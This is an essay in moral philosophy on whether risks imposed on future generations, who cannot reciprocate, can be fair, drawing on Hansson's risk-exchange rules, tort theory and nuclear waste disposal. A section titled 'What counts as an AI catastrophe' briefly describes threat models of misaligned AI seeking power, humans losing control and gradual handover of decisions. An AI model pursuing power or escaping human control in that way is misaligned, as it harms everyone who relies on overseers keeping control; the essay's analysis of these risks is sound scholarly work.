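# Fair exchange of risks when future generations cannot reciprocate

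## What is the problem of one-way risk between generations?

Moral philosophers ask when one person may expose another to risk. On one view, this is permissible when the risk runs both ways and everyone gains from the arrangement, as with driving. This view fits risks between people who are alive at the same time better than it fits the risks a society's technology poses to people born after everyone now living has died, since those people cannot put anyone alive today at risk. Philosophers of intergenerational justice, who study what people of one period owe to people of another, have long argued over whether this lack of reciprocity matters. Advanced artificial intelligence is a new case, because its developers work now and, if it goes badly wrong, some of those who suffer may live much later.

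### Two drivers and a repository

Two drivers in the same town each slightly raise the chance that the other will die in a crash, and neither asked the other's permission. Few people think that either does wrong by driving carefully to work. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) explains this as a trade. If everyone else may drive and expose one person to certain risks, that person may drive too and expose everyone else to the corresponding risks, and all of them are better off. Taken alone, a stranger's driving in Stockholm is of no use to Hansson, as he remarks. It raises his chances of an accident or of illness from air pollution, and he can accept this because he may do the same.

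A generation that runs nuclear power stations and buries the spent fuel leaves the waste to later generations. Finland's government licensed the world's first permanent repository for spent fuel in October 2026. According to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026), the waste company Posiva will seal the fuel in copper canisters and lower them into holes in bedrock 1.9 billion years old. The fuel will stay highly radioactive for tens of thousands of years, and its radioactivity will take about 100,000 years to fall to the level of the uranium ore it came from. At thirty years to a generation, more than three thousand generations will live with the waste of five reactors. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) estimates that there will be about 3,300 canisters. Posiva expects to keep burying them until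 the 2120s, after which it will close the site and the Finnish state will take over responsibility.

Suppose a canister of radioactive waste buried in 2026 fails in the year 5000, and people living nearby develop cancer. They never used the electricity from the reactor that produced the waste, and they cannot impose a similar risk on the engineers who buried it. Allowing them to bury their own waste would not make the exchange fair, because that waste would endanger people who live even later. *Conflicting Views on a Neutrality Criterion for Radioactive Waste Management* (1983) calls the disposal of radioactive waste "a paradigm of an intergenerational moral problem".

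The missing exchange may not fully explain why the second case looks worse, though. In a 1995 collective opinion, a committee of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency defended burial on ethical grounds. It held that later people should get at least the level of safety that is acceptable today, and that sealed rock protects them better than guarded stores, which a future society might neglect. This standard limits the size of the risk but doesn't require anyone to give anything back, so someone who accepts it could reply that the people of the year 5000 have no complaint as long as their danger is small enough. The committee also observed that every generation leaves its successors a mixture of burdens and benefits, so those people may have gained something from the reactors after all. The two cases differ in who gains as well as in the direction of the risk, and intuition alone does not settle which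 difference makes the second look worse.

### Risk and the act of imposing it

Hansson counts five common uses of "risk" in technical writing. The word can mean an unwanted event that may or may not happen (lung cancer), the cause of such an event (smoking), its probability, or its probability multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be. Decision theorists also call a choice "under risk" when the chooser knows the probabilities. Professional risk analysts mostly use the multiplied figure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing fifty people comes to 0.05 expected deaths, half the figure for a one-in-ten chance of killing one person. The figure is the same whether the fifty people chose the danger or a factory upstream exposed them to it without asking.

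Hansson objects to that indifference to persons. He writes that risks do not just exist; people take them, run them or impose them. For the drivers and the repository, "risk" can simply mean a chance of harm, and an act imposes a risk if it raises the chance of harm to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of someone who throws a brick off a high building without first checking whether anybody is below. Even if the brick hits no one, the act put people in danger. It also differs morally from aiming the brick at somebody, but a probability alone would not show that difference.

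Almost everything people do imposes some risk on others, so a strict right never to be exposed to risk would make social life impossible. Hansson therefore starts from a right that other considerations can override, and asks when they do. He argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

The difference between known and estimated probabilities matters for every question about the far future. Engineers know from experience how often a long-used component fails, but for a new type they have only experts' estimates, which they must keep revising. Hansson thinks that nearly all real decisions rely on such estimates, and that people who treat the probabilities as known have chosen to simplify. The chance that advanced AI will end in disaster is also an estimate, since there is no record of past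 cases to count.

### Generations that never meet

"Generation" can mean one of the age groups that everyone passes through, such as the young or the old, or a birth cohort, such as the people born after a war, whose members belong to it for life. One-way risk is a problem about birth cohorts. Campos (2018), in *Intergenerational Justice Today*, distinguishes justice between young and old from justice between present people and past or future ones. He argues that general theories of justice can deal with the young and the old because both are there to make claims on each other.

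Cohorts overlap if some of their members are alive at the same time. A twenty-year-old who helps seal the Finnish tunnels in 2125 will be born after all the ministers who granted the licence have died. But that worker may well know people who are babies in 2026, and those babies share some years with the ministers. So each cohort overlaps with its neighbours, but cohorts far enough apart do not overlap. Philosophers call these non-overlapping generations, and the hard questions arise between them.

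People who never coexist cannot trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* begins its list of differences between contemporaries and non-contemporaries with the fact that non-contemporaries do not cooperate or exchange anything in kind. Some philosophers have therefore doubted that justice applies between them. Others reply that people can reciprocate indirectly, by benefiting a third party instead of the person who made the original sacrifice. This broadens what counts as an exchange, but people in the distant future still cannot reciprocate toward those who endangered them.

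Power between distant generations also runs one way. Among contemporaries it can shift, and a villager whom a factory owner ignores this year may win a lawsuit against the owner next year. But people living in 2026 can use up a natural resource and leave the people of 5000 too few options, unless those later people have the technology to adapt. The people of 5000 cannot make the lives of people in 2026 better or worse, although they might frustrate what the dead had hoped for.

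How much this imbalance matters depends partly on a dispute about what rights are. According to the will theory, having a right means being able to insist on it or waive it. People who can never have power over the living therefore have no rights against them, and considerations of justice do not apply to how the living treat them. According to the interest theory, a right protects some interest of the people who have it, whether or not they can enforce it. A child of the year 5000 has an interest in clean water, so present conduct can violate the rights she will have once she exists. Neither theory was designed for future generations, and a reader's judgment about one-way risk may depend on which theory seems right for infants or people in a coma, who cannot exercise their rights either.

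Future people cannot consent to the risks we impose on them, but drivers have not individually consented to the risks they face either, so consent separates the two cases less clearly than it seems to. Hansson points out that giving each resident a veto over every other resident's car would produce "a society of stalemates". Drivers instead have mutual permission to impose risks on one another, which substitutes for individual consent. They also have a say in the system, because they can vote for lower speed limits or sue a reckless neighbour. Future people have no such mutual permission with us and no say in our decisions. Some political theorists conclude that existing institutions systematically favour the living, and propose constitutional limits, or offices and trustees to represent future people.

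Finally, present choices determine whether future people will exist, how many there will be, and who they will be. Contemporaries have no such power over one another, though they can end one another's lives. Couples decide whether to have children, and a catastrophe could stop anyone from having them. More ordinary decisions also change who meets whom and when, and therefore who is born. The European Commission found that more than a million babies may owe their existence to Erasmus, a student exchange scheme that more than 15 million people have joined since 1987.

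### The non-identity problem

This dependence produces a puzzle that several philosophers found independently around 1980 and that Derek Parfit developed most forcefully. Suppose a country uses up its resources quickly instead of conserving them. Two centuries later, a woman lives there in poorer conditions than conservation would have brought, though her life is well worth living. Has the choice harmed her? Under conservation, people would have worked in other places, met other partners and had children at other times, so she and her parents would probably never have existed. She therefore cannot say that the policy made her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

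The reasoning rests on assumptions that can be questioned. One is that a person's identity depends on the particular egg and sperm from which she grew. Another is that harm is comparative, so that an act harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Many who resist the conclusion change this second assumption. On a threshold account, an act can harm a person by bringing her into existence below some level of well-being that she is owed, even if she would not otherwise have existed. Anyone whom the policy leaves in serious want would then have a complaint against it. But the threshold account doesn't explain why a thief harms a rich man by taking his spare car, since the man remains far above any plausible threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can combine the comparative and threshold accounts, counting an act as a possible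 harm if it meets the conditions of either. Another response is to judge the policy by how good or bad the resulting world is, whoever lives in it, instead of looking for a person it harms.

The puzzle applies to benefits as well as harms, which matters for a test based on exchange. If the woman is no worse off because of the policy, then by the same comparison she is no better off because of it. Hansson's condition that the system must work to the exposed person's advantage therefore needs another point of comparison before it can apply to her.

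### What counts as an AI catastrophe

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call a risk catastrophic only if it involves at least 100 million deaths, from one event or several linked ones, or something morally about as bad. That number is just over 1% of people now alive. Including outcomes that are morally about as bad matters as much as the number, because it covers cases in which few people die but humanity permanently loses control of its affairs.

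Researchers take the danger seriously largely because the leading companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field and able to act on their own over long periods. If such a system had aims that conflicted with human values, it might seek power and resources, which are useful for almost any aim, and people might be unable to stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the AI scientists Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among those who have voiced concern about such systems. Developers commonly answer that they will first solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI act as its designers and users intend. But what researchers learn from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published plans that rely on future AI to help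 with the work. Competition adds to the danger because a company or state that fears falling behind has a reason to spend less time on safety.

The outcomes fall into three kinds, which leave later generations in very different positions.

- **Extinction.** Everyone dies, perhaps after AI systems with hostile aims have taken over. No later people remain to bear the harm. On the view that only people who exist at some time count, those who never come into existence have no complaint, and the case against extinction has to rest on the deaths of people who do exist or on the value of a future that does not happen.
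- **Collapse with survivors.** A war to stop a rival from building AGI might cause it, or a run of disruptions that successively weaken society until its systems break down together. The survivors' descendants would live in a poorer and more dangerous world, and they would mostly be different people from those who would have lived without the collapse. The non-identity problem applies to them in full.
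- **A lasting bad order.** A small group could use AI under its control to dominate everyone else, or people could hand over decisions to AI systems bit by bit until nobody can take them back. Generations might go on being born into subjection for as long as the order held. A threshold account of harm has most to offer here, because many of them could fall below any level that a person is owed.

In each of these outcomes, some of the danger may also fall on the developers and their contemporaries, and if AI goes well, some of its benefits, such as cures for diseases, may reach people far in the future. But when people never coexist, only the earlier ones can endanger the later ones. The developers of the 2020s can endanger someone born in 2200, who can neither endanger nor excuse them. Does such a one-way risk fail a test based on exchange?

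## What makes an exchange of risks fair?

Whether a one-way risk fails an exchange-based test depends on what the test requires, which is easier to see among people alive at the same time. The test is a compromise between two simpler views. One is that people have a strict right against all risk, which would forbid driving. The other is that a risk is acceptable whenever its total benefits exceed its total harms, however they are distributed.

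Hansson uses an imagined gas leak in a chemical factory to show what adding up totals can require. Only one repairman can fix the leak in time, and if he goes in he has a nine-in-ten chance of dying in an explosion just after finishing the job. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if the gas is released, so a manager who minimises expected deaths must send him. Hansson argues that a rational manager could refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. In a more ordinary case, a polluting plant in Sweden brings the whole population economic benefits that outweigh its health risks, but the people living next to it bear all of the health risk and get a much smaller share of the benefits.

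### Why not set a probability limit?

One way to soften the strict right is to make an exception for small enough risks. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely a rights-violating harm must be for the risk itself to violate the victim's rights. He doubted that any specific probability could serve as the threshold. Defenders of strict rights hold that stealing even a pin violates its owner's rights. Since they set no minimum size for a certain harm, it is hard to see how they could justify a minimum probability for an uncertain one.

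Hansson accepts that a slight chance of a serious harm need not count the same as a slight harm. But he thinks the objection holds, because when a theory protects people so uncompromisingly against one another, there is no principled way within the theory to set a threshold for either.

Limits of this kind exist in practice. The most common proposals treat a risk of death as negligible if it is below one in 100,000 or one in a million. Hansson reports that people accept these levels, but that does not show that the levels are acceptable. They are also far below what researchers can observe. Even the most sensitive studies may miss an increase of one in a hundred in a person's lifetime risk of a common fatal illness such as lung cancer. A chemical could therefore exceed the looser limit a thousandfold without anyone detecting its effects.

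### Hansson's five rules

Instead of a number, Hansson looks for a rule about when the right gives way, and he tries five in turn.

Rule 1 allows people to expose someone to a risk only if the benefit outweighs it. The benefit can go to anyone, so the Swedish plant satisfies the rule no matter how little its neighbours gain. This is the total-benefit view again, and Hansson rejects it for the same reason.

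Rule 2 requires the greater benefit to go to the exposed person herself. This protects the plant's neighbours, but it also forbids strangers from driving, and Hansson thinks it would stop almost all technology.

Rule 3 keeps that permission and also lets people expose someone to a risk if it belongs to a system in which several people face the same risk, and if her benefits from the system outweigh the risk to her. Driving is now allowed. But the rule covers only exchanges of the same kind of risk, which Hansson compares to trading apples for apples and not apples for pears. Suppose a factory near one woman's home makes a product she never uses and releases a chemical that very slightly endangers her health. A distant factory makes a product she does use, and its emissions endanger a man who doesn't use that product but does use the one made near her. Each of them benefits from a risk that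 the other bears, but because the chemicals are different, the two people do not face the same risk and rule 3 does not cover them.

Rule 4 therefore drops the requirement of sameness. It permits a risk if the risk is part of a social system for risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This covers the two factories, as well as much longer chains in which nobody could trace who endangers whom. Hansson's counterexample is a society with two classes of workers. The upper class leads a protected life, while the lower class does the dangerous jobs and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. Rule 4 allows this system because it works to everyone's advantage.

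Rule 5 adds that the system must be equitable, so each exposed person can demand a fair share of the advantages, not just some advantage. Hansson settles on this criterion, though he calls it preliminary. An ordinary risk-benefit analyst has to show that a risk is worth taking overall, whereas under rule 5 someone who endangers Ms Smith has to justify exposing her in particular.

Hansson later made the criterion more specific. *The Ethics of Risk* (Hansson 2013) pairs justice with equal influence in its chapter on fair exchanges. *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications* (Rogers, Entwistle and Carter 2019), a paper on health care, describes his approach as covering whether people accept a risk, how far they can influence it, and how advantages and risks are distributed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a society can be required to remove, or compensate for, the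 inequalities that disease and disability cause.

Influence matters because a generous ruler could divide risks and benefits fairly without consulting anybody. The lower class in Hansson's example might get better pay and still have no say over its machines. Equal influence cannot mean that each person has a veto, because that would bring back the stalemate. A workable version would give each person as much say as possible, provided that everyone in the same position could have the same say without losing the benefits that justify the risk.

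### A ledger for two drivers

Suppose Anna and Ben are the only drivers in a town. Driving is worth 3 units to each of them, after subtracting the risk that their own mistakes pose to themselves. Each also imposes a risk on the other by driving, equivalent to a loss of 1 unit.

| | Anna | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither drives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Anna drives | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Both drive | 3 − 1 = +2 | 3 − 1 = +2 | +4 |

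Rule 1 lets Anna drive alone, because her gain of 3 exceeds Ben's loss of 1. Rule 2 forbids this, because Ben gets nothing in return for his risk. For the same reason, it also forbids Ben from driving, which leaves both at zero when each could have had 2. Rule 3 lets both of them drive.

Even when both drive, Ben doesn't benefit from Anna's driving. His 3 units come from his own driving, and he would keep all 3 if she stayed at home. Anna instead gives him permission to endanger her. So the two are trading permissions, and the trade looks good for Ben only if her permission to drive and his belong to a single system.

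A third person, Carla, is blind and cannot drive. She bears 1 unit of risk from each driver, and permission to drive is worth nothing to her. If she gets deliveries and visitors worth 2.5 units because of the roads, she comes out 0.5 ahead. That satisfies rule 4, but because of her disability she gets a quarter of what each driver gets. A taxi subsidy that costs each driver 0.5 and is worth 1 to Carla would leave all three with 1.5. Hansson does not say that shares must be exactly equal, but his later addition about disability calls for this kind of correction.

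People like Carla also come up in the legal literature. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a reviewer of the legal philosopher John Oberdiek's book on risk grants that a pedestrian who never drives is more vulnerable than one who does. But most people both impose and bear risks, and the reviewer thinks that judging risks mainly from the victim's side may lead us to condemn too much where risks are reciprocal and many people share the benefits.

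### Who pays when risks are unequal

Tort law determines when someone who injures another person must pay compensation. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that much of this law depends on whether the two parties imposed similar risks on each other. In his view, a victim is entitled to compensation if the injury came from a non-reciprocal risk, meaning one greater in degree and different in order from any the victim imposed in return. An airline must pay for damage on the ground even if its pilot was careful, because householders do not endanger aircraft. Two planes flying near each other impose similar risks, so after a mid-air collision the victim must show that someone flew or maintained a plane negligently. Fletcher treats negligence as a non-reciprocal risk too, since a careless driver imposes more risk than ordinary drivers impose on one another.

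He bases this on the principle that everyone has a right to as much security from risk as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. This principle of equal security determines who must pay, not what is forbidden. In one of his main cases, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 1910, a ship's captain kept his vessel tied to another company's dock through a two-day storm because putting to sea would have been foolhardy. The ship battered the dock and did $500 worth of damage. The court agreed that staying was reasonable but still made the shipping company pay. Fletcher argues that the company owed damages because the ship endangered the dock in a way that the dock did not endanger the ship. If two ships had been tied to the same buoy, each would have endangered the other and neither owner would have owed anything.

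Fletcher accepts that a society may need to distribute risks unequally, and he describes damages as a way of "taxing, but not prohibiting, socially useful activities". He does not argue that non-reciprocal risks are wrong, or that everyone who imposes them must pay. Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, reduces the theory to two principles, and the second excuses people whose accident or mistake was faultless. In a Utah case, a company's blasting so frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm that they killed 230 of their young. The court dismissed the farmer's claim because the company could not have anticipated this. Fletcher thinks that even when an excuse succeeds, the victim of a non-reciprocal risk has been deprived of equal security and might deserve priority in a public insurance scheme.

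If Anna buys a heavy truck that imposes a risk of 2 on Ben, he still gains 1 from the arrangement, while she gains 2. Under rule 5, someone has to decide whether 1 is a fair share. Fletcher would ignore the benefits and compare only the risks. Under his principle, Anna may keep the truck, but if it injures Ben, she presumably owes him damages even if she drove carefully.

Charles Fried, an American legal philosopher, had already given a related account in *An Anatomy of Values* (1970). He imagined that people who live together contribute to a common pool of risks, from which each may draw when pursuing serious enough ends. An ambulance driver may draw more heavily on the pool than someone racing for fun. Fried's account concerns what people may do and takes their purposes into account, which Fletcher deliberately avoids. It also lets one person draw on the pool by driving and another by keeping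 a horse. Keating (2000) argues in *Distributive and Corrective Justice* that accident lawyers who care about fairness should concentrate on dividing the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly, which is close to rule 5.

Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argues that Fletcher's principle has implications he did not intend. If the wrong lies in unequal security, it occurs while the plane is flying, whether or not it crashes, and the airline gains nothing from the crash itself. On this principle, owners should pay for every unmatched risk they impose, including those that never injure anyone, and a fund collecting from owners of pit bulls and large cars should replace most lawsuits. Hurd considers this an objection to the theory because courts have never awarded damages for risk alone. Someone concerned with permission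 rather than compensation could accept her reasoning and conclude that people exposed to a one-sided risk are owed something before any accident.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, doubts that reciprocity matters much even for compensation. He finds no compelling moral reason behind it and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. If Ben could avoid Anna's truck by taking an equally good road, his complaint seems weaker even though the risk is just as one-sided. This objection is stronger against Fletcher than against Hansson, whose rules count benefits from the start. But none of the five rules mentions whether the exposed person could have avoided the danger, and only the later condition about influence comes close.

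### What counts as one system?

The trade between Anna and Ben is fair under the rules only if her driving and his count as one system, but the rules include no way to decide that. Treating each trip as a separate system would rule out every trip, while treating the whole economy as one system would allow almost anything. Suppose a factory imposes on Ben a risk worth 1.5 to make a product he never uses. His gain falls from 2 to 0.5, but the owner can point out that Ben still gains overall, because his benefit from driving offsets the risk from the factory's pollution.

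Hansson can correctly answer that Ben may not be getting a fair share, but this answer depends almost entirely on the meaning of "equitable", which he leaves to be specified. A narrower reply would count risks as part of one system only if they fall under a general permission from which the exposed person also benefits. This would include the risks from Hansson's two factories, because a permission to release small amounts of chemicals gives both neighbours products they use, but it would exclude the risks from a dump that serves only its owner. People would still dispute how broadly to describe a permission, since the owner will want a broad description and the neighbour a narrow one.

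Fletcher faces the same difficulty. He says that keeping pets is reciprocal within the whole community, that driving is reciprocal among normal drivers, and that negligent driving might be reciprocal among negligent drivers. So when one careless driver hits another, whether the first owes anything depends on which group a judge places them in.

### Better off than what?

Whether a system works to someone's advantage depends on what it is compared with. Hansson compares the lower class in his example with people living outside society, which is a very low standard. The ledger compares driving with a town that has no cars. Suppose speed limiters would reduce each driver's benefit from 3 to 2.8 and the risk from 1 to 0.3. Anna and Ben would then each have a net benefit of 2.5 instead of 2. Driving without limiters is still better for both than not driving, and they share the gain equally, so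 it seems to pass rule 5 even though both would be better off with limiters.

Hurd makes a similar objection to Fletcher. Speeding on Californian freeways may be so common that everyone imposes the same risk on everyone else. Fletcher's theory would then not count it as negligent, but its costs could still exceed its benefits, so equality between the parties doesn't show that the risk was worth taking.

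Hansson's defenders could measure advantage against the best system that people could adopt, which would require speed limiters. But few existing systems are the best available, so much of ordinary life would be unfair by this standard. The defenders could also rely on equal influence, since drivers who want limiters can vote for them. This reply seems more practical, though it protects only people who can vote.

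### Comparing unlike risks

Fletcher raised the question of how to compare risks. A dog and a cat presumably create offsetting risks, but he was less sure about a car and a bicycle, or about one man who plays baseball in the street and another who hunts quail behind his house. He also wondered whether everyone in a farming district has to spray crops from the air for the risk to count as reciprocal, or if half is enough.

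Hurd thinks these doubts should have led him to abandon the theory. A judge assessing a rottweiler could count rottweiler bites, dog bites, animal bites or physical injuries in general, and the theory gives no way to choose the right category. If one neighbour keeps an ocelot, which tends to pounce from high places, and another hangs heavy safes over the pavement, a judge might say that both create "risks from above", but that category would also include golfers and people who keep pigeons. Nor can a judge compare only the neighbours' animals, because neighbours create other risks too. A woman whose only pets are goldfish may have a tractor that could roll and a pond that could flood, and together these might endanger her neighbour as much as his pit bull endangers her.

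Hansson is less exposed to this objection because he stopped looking for matching kinds of risk at rule 4. He needs to know only how likely each harm is and how bad it would be for the person, so a one-in-a-million chance of death is equally large whatever causes it. But he still has to weigh a chance of cancer against the use of a product. In the ledger, both are expressed in the same units, and people who agree on every probability may disagree about those units.

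Hurd also objects, more deeply, that risks do not exist in the world at all. If physical causes settle in advance what happens to everyday objects, a bullet that misses could never have hit. A judgment of risk then only summarises what somebody knows. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, reports a similar argument by the philosopher Stephen Perry. In Perry's example, about a quarter of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work will develop severe respiratory disease. But each man either has the traits that will make him ill or lacks them, so the 25% describes the group and no individual in it. Since Anna and Ben may have different evidence, Hurd asks whose knowledge should determine the risk. She sees no moral reason to prefer the viewpoint of an imaginary third person.

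This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that a risk takes something from its victim even if no accident follows. It is less serious for a test of what people may do. An engineer who sends a heavy load across a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing seems to act wrongly even if the bridge holds. She can decide only on the evidence she has, so a standard that depended on the actual outcome could not guide her.

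### Rights without an exchange

Steigleder tries to solve the original problem without any trade. Drawing on Immanuel Kant and the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, he starts from the dignity of persons, which gives everyone a claim to the conditions needed to lead a self-determined life, including physical safety and freedom to act. He derives two principles from this. Every person has a right that others not expose her to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons, and a right, within limits, to do things that impose risks on others.

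The principle that governs a case depends on the kind of risk. A general ban on risks to freedom, or F-risks, would restrict people's freedom too much. Ordinary careful driving looks like an F-risk, because forbidding it would leave people unable to do much of what they want with their lives. Generally permitting risks to well-being, or W-risks, would do too much damage to the well-being of those exposed, so anyone who imposes such a risk needs a sufficient reason. Running a factory that seriously endangers its neighbours looks like a W-risk.

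Under Hansson's rule, the drivers may endanger Carla only if she gets a fair share of the advantages. If their driving is an F-risk, Steigleder's principles may allow it even if she gains nothing. But she has a right against W-risks even if she cannot drive, endanger anyone, or offer anything in return. The repairman has similar protection, since Steigleder holds that nobody may sacrifice one person even for a large number of others. A manager could not send him to an almost certain death merely because doing so would lower the expected number of deaths.

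## Does a risk that runs only one way fail the test outright?

Someone born in 2200 cannot endanger the people who built the AI systems of the 2020s. A critic could argue that the risk between them runs only one way and therefore fails the test outright.

1. Everyone has a right that others not expose her to risk, although other considerations can override it.
2. Where she has not consented, only a fair exchange of risks overrides that right.
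3. An exchange is fair only if the exposed person imposes a reciprocal risk on whoever exposes her.
4. Nobody can impose a risk on people who died before she was born.
5. The developers of advanced AI expose such later people to a risk of catastrophe.
6. So the developers wrong them.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true. Premise 4 is the least doubtful. People in 2200 cannot injure or kill an engineer who is already dead, so nothing they do to her matches a risk of catastrophe. They could still ruin her reputation or abandon her life's work, and some philosophers think this can harm her. Hansson, whose account supplies the first two premises, doesn't hold the third.

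### The ledger with one direction removed

In the two-driver example, Anna and Ben each gain 3 units from driving and impose a loss of 1 on the other. A one-way version replaces Ben with Dora, who will be born after Anna has died. Anna does something worth 3 units to her that leaves Dora with a risk equivalent to a loss of 1.

| | Anna | Dora | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna refrains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
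| Anna acts and Dora inherits only the risk | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Anna acts and Dora also inherits a benefit of 4 | +3 | 4 − 1 = +3 | +6 |

When Dora inherits only the risk, the figures are the same as when Anna drives and Ben stays at home. Ben's situation was easily fixed by letting him drive too, but permission to endanger Anna is worth nothing to Dora. If Anna's act counts as a system of its own, four of Hansson's five rules forbid it, and only the rule that adds up everyone's benefits allows it.

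Limiting Dora's risk to a level that Anna's contemporaries accept for themselves would not obviously make this fair. Kermisch and Depaus consider such a limit in a chapter of *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, edited by Placani and Broadhead (2024). International bodies already apply one to buried nuclear waste. The usual ceiling for a repository is 0.3 millisieverts of radiation a year, about an eighth of what an average person receives from natural sources. Kermisch and Depaus still call it uncertain whether we may impose risks similar to our own on later people, because it is we who have benefited from nuclear power. In the ledger, if Anna and Dora each bore a risk of 1 and only Anna gained 3 from the act, she would still end up 3 units ahead of Dora.

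The inherited benefit changes this. Dora still imposes no risk on Anna, so the act still fails a test that requires reciprocal risks. But Hansson's final rule requires an equitable system that works to the exposed person's advantage, and Dora now gains 3, as much as Anna does. Even his second rule, which is strict enough to forbid ordinary driving, allows the act, because Dora herself receives a direct benefit that outweighs her risk. The rule forbids Anna's driving because Ben gained nothing from it. Premise 3 is therefore false as an account of Hansson's test.

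A defender of the developers would still have to show where the 4 units come from. If AI produces a cure that Dora uses, her benefit and her risk have the same source. If Anna's generation leaves Dora dangerous AI and, separately, good roads, the roads offset the danger only if both belong to one system. The factory owner in Ben's town used the same reasoning to offset the factory's pollution with Ben's gains from driving.

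Dora might also have received nearly the same benefit at less risk. Suppose slower, more careful work would reduce Anna's gain to 2, Dora's benefit to 3.8 and Dora's risk to 0.2. Dora's net benefit would rise from 3 to 3.6, but the total would fall from 6 to 5.6. Someone who counts only totals would therefore prefer the faster work, in which Anna gains at Dora's expense.

*Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* discusses the philosopher Aaron James's view that fairness requires people to take reasonably available precautions, so that everyone who bears a risk can expect benefits that compare favourably with their losses. The faster work gives Dora a seemingly favourable ratio of four to one, but Anna has skipped a precaution that would have raised it to nineteen to one. The paper accepts James's standard only for irreversible risks, in societies whose background conditions are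 imperfectly just. It argues that compensation can correct the unfairness of a reversible risk afterwards. Permanent loss of human control is irreversible by definition, so any unfairness in that risk needs attention beforehand.

The risks being exchanged are also measured as averages, which are less informative about a single catastrophe than about traffic accidents. Hansson gives the example of a seat-belt law that lowers expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300. With so many separate accidents, chance mostly evens out, and about a hundred more people survive each year. He argues that chance doesn't even out in this way for extreme events such as a nuclear war, even if everyone always chose the option with the best average.

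An AI catastrophe is the same kind of risk as the nuclear war. Either it happens, and Dora and her contemporaries all suffer and probably lose the inherited benefits too, or it doesn't, and they all gain. None of them ends up with the 3 units in the table, whereas most drivers end up with roughly the total in their ledger. A good expected figure is therefore weaker evidence that the system works to Dora's advantage than that it works to Ben's.

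### Can Dora have a say?

Hansson's later requirement of equal influence is a bigger problem than premise 3. Meyer, Schuppert, Stelzer and Placani describe his mature view as a societal risk contract, in which the members of a society decide together which risks they may impose on one another (chapter in *Towards the Ethics of a Green Future*, edited by Düwell, Bos and van Steenbergen, 2018). Carla, the blind pedestrian, can at least vote for lower speed limits, but Dora cannot vote, sue or protest until long after Anna has acted. If equal influence is a strict condition, the exchange fails the test no matter how much Dora inherits.

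One reply is to appoint people to speak for her. Ekeli (2004), in *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics*, considers a forum where scientific experts meet the people a risk might harm and the people who would benefit from it. He thinks such a forum is a just way to decide only if somebody represents future people, because anyone who wants to exclude an affected party has to justify doing so. But he doubts that representation is easy to arrange, since someone has to choose the representatives and set their mandate, and the people they represent may have conflicting interests. Ekeli borrows an example from the legal scholar Christopher Stone, in which unrestrained use of fossil fuels benefits several generations and brings disaster after about 200 years. A guardian would have to decide whether to protect the earlier generations or the later ones. AI could divide future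 people in the same way if rapid deployment brought cures to people in 2080 but left those of 2200 unable to take back control.

Dora's guardian would also need a view about taking risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two views of a thought experiment in which people choose a social order without knowing what place they will have in it. John Rawls thought they would choose the order whose worst position is as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought they would weigh each position by its probability, so that if a fifth of the population were migrant workers, each person would assume a 20% chance of being one. A guardian who reasoned like Harsanyi could accept the risk for the sake of the inherited benefit. A guardian who applied Rawls's caution to the risk of catastrophe would probably refuse, since a cure is little use to someone the catastrophe kills. Hansson objects that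 contract theorists have not shown that people with different rules for deciding under risk could agree. The guardian's consent might therefore depend more on the views of whoever appointed the guardian than on Dora.

We can also give later people influence by leaving them able to change what we have done. Some countries plan to keep buried nuclear waste retrievable, so that later people can move it to a safer place or recycle it. Kermisch and Depaus point out that this helps only those who still know the waste is there. The French nuclear safety authority expects this knowledge to last at least 500 years, but the waste stays harmful for several hundred thousand. Keeping the tunnels open also weakens the barriers that protect everyone who comes later. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that thieves could remove waste from a retrievable repository within days, but would need several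 years to remove it from a sealed one. Kermisch and Depaus conclude that waste should be retrievable only for a limited time.

With nuclear waste, giving near generations more influence can put remote ones in more danger. With AI, influence and safety may conflict less. If people in 2200 can still switch a system off, they have a choice and are less likely to lose control permanently. Developers who wanted to come closer to equal influence could therefore start by avoiding irreversible deployments, although Dora would still have no say in the original decision.

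### Wrong, or no claim at all?

If the exchange fails because Dora inherits too little or has no influence, the implications depend on what people were entitled to before any exchange.

Hansson starts from Dora's right against risk, so Anna acts wrongly if she exposes Dora to risk without an exchange that justifies it. But if claims arise only from exchange, Dora has no claim without one, and Anna does her no injustice. David Gauthier, who understands justice as mutual advantage, is the best-known philosopher to start from this second view.

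So the two views reach opposite verdicts on Anna from the same lack of exchange. No further fact about AI, or about how generations are related, would settle which view is right. The fact that future people cannot reciprocate is not by itself a reason for either verdict, and two people can agree about who bears the risks and who benefits yet disagree completely about what Anna owes.

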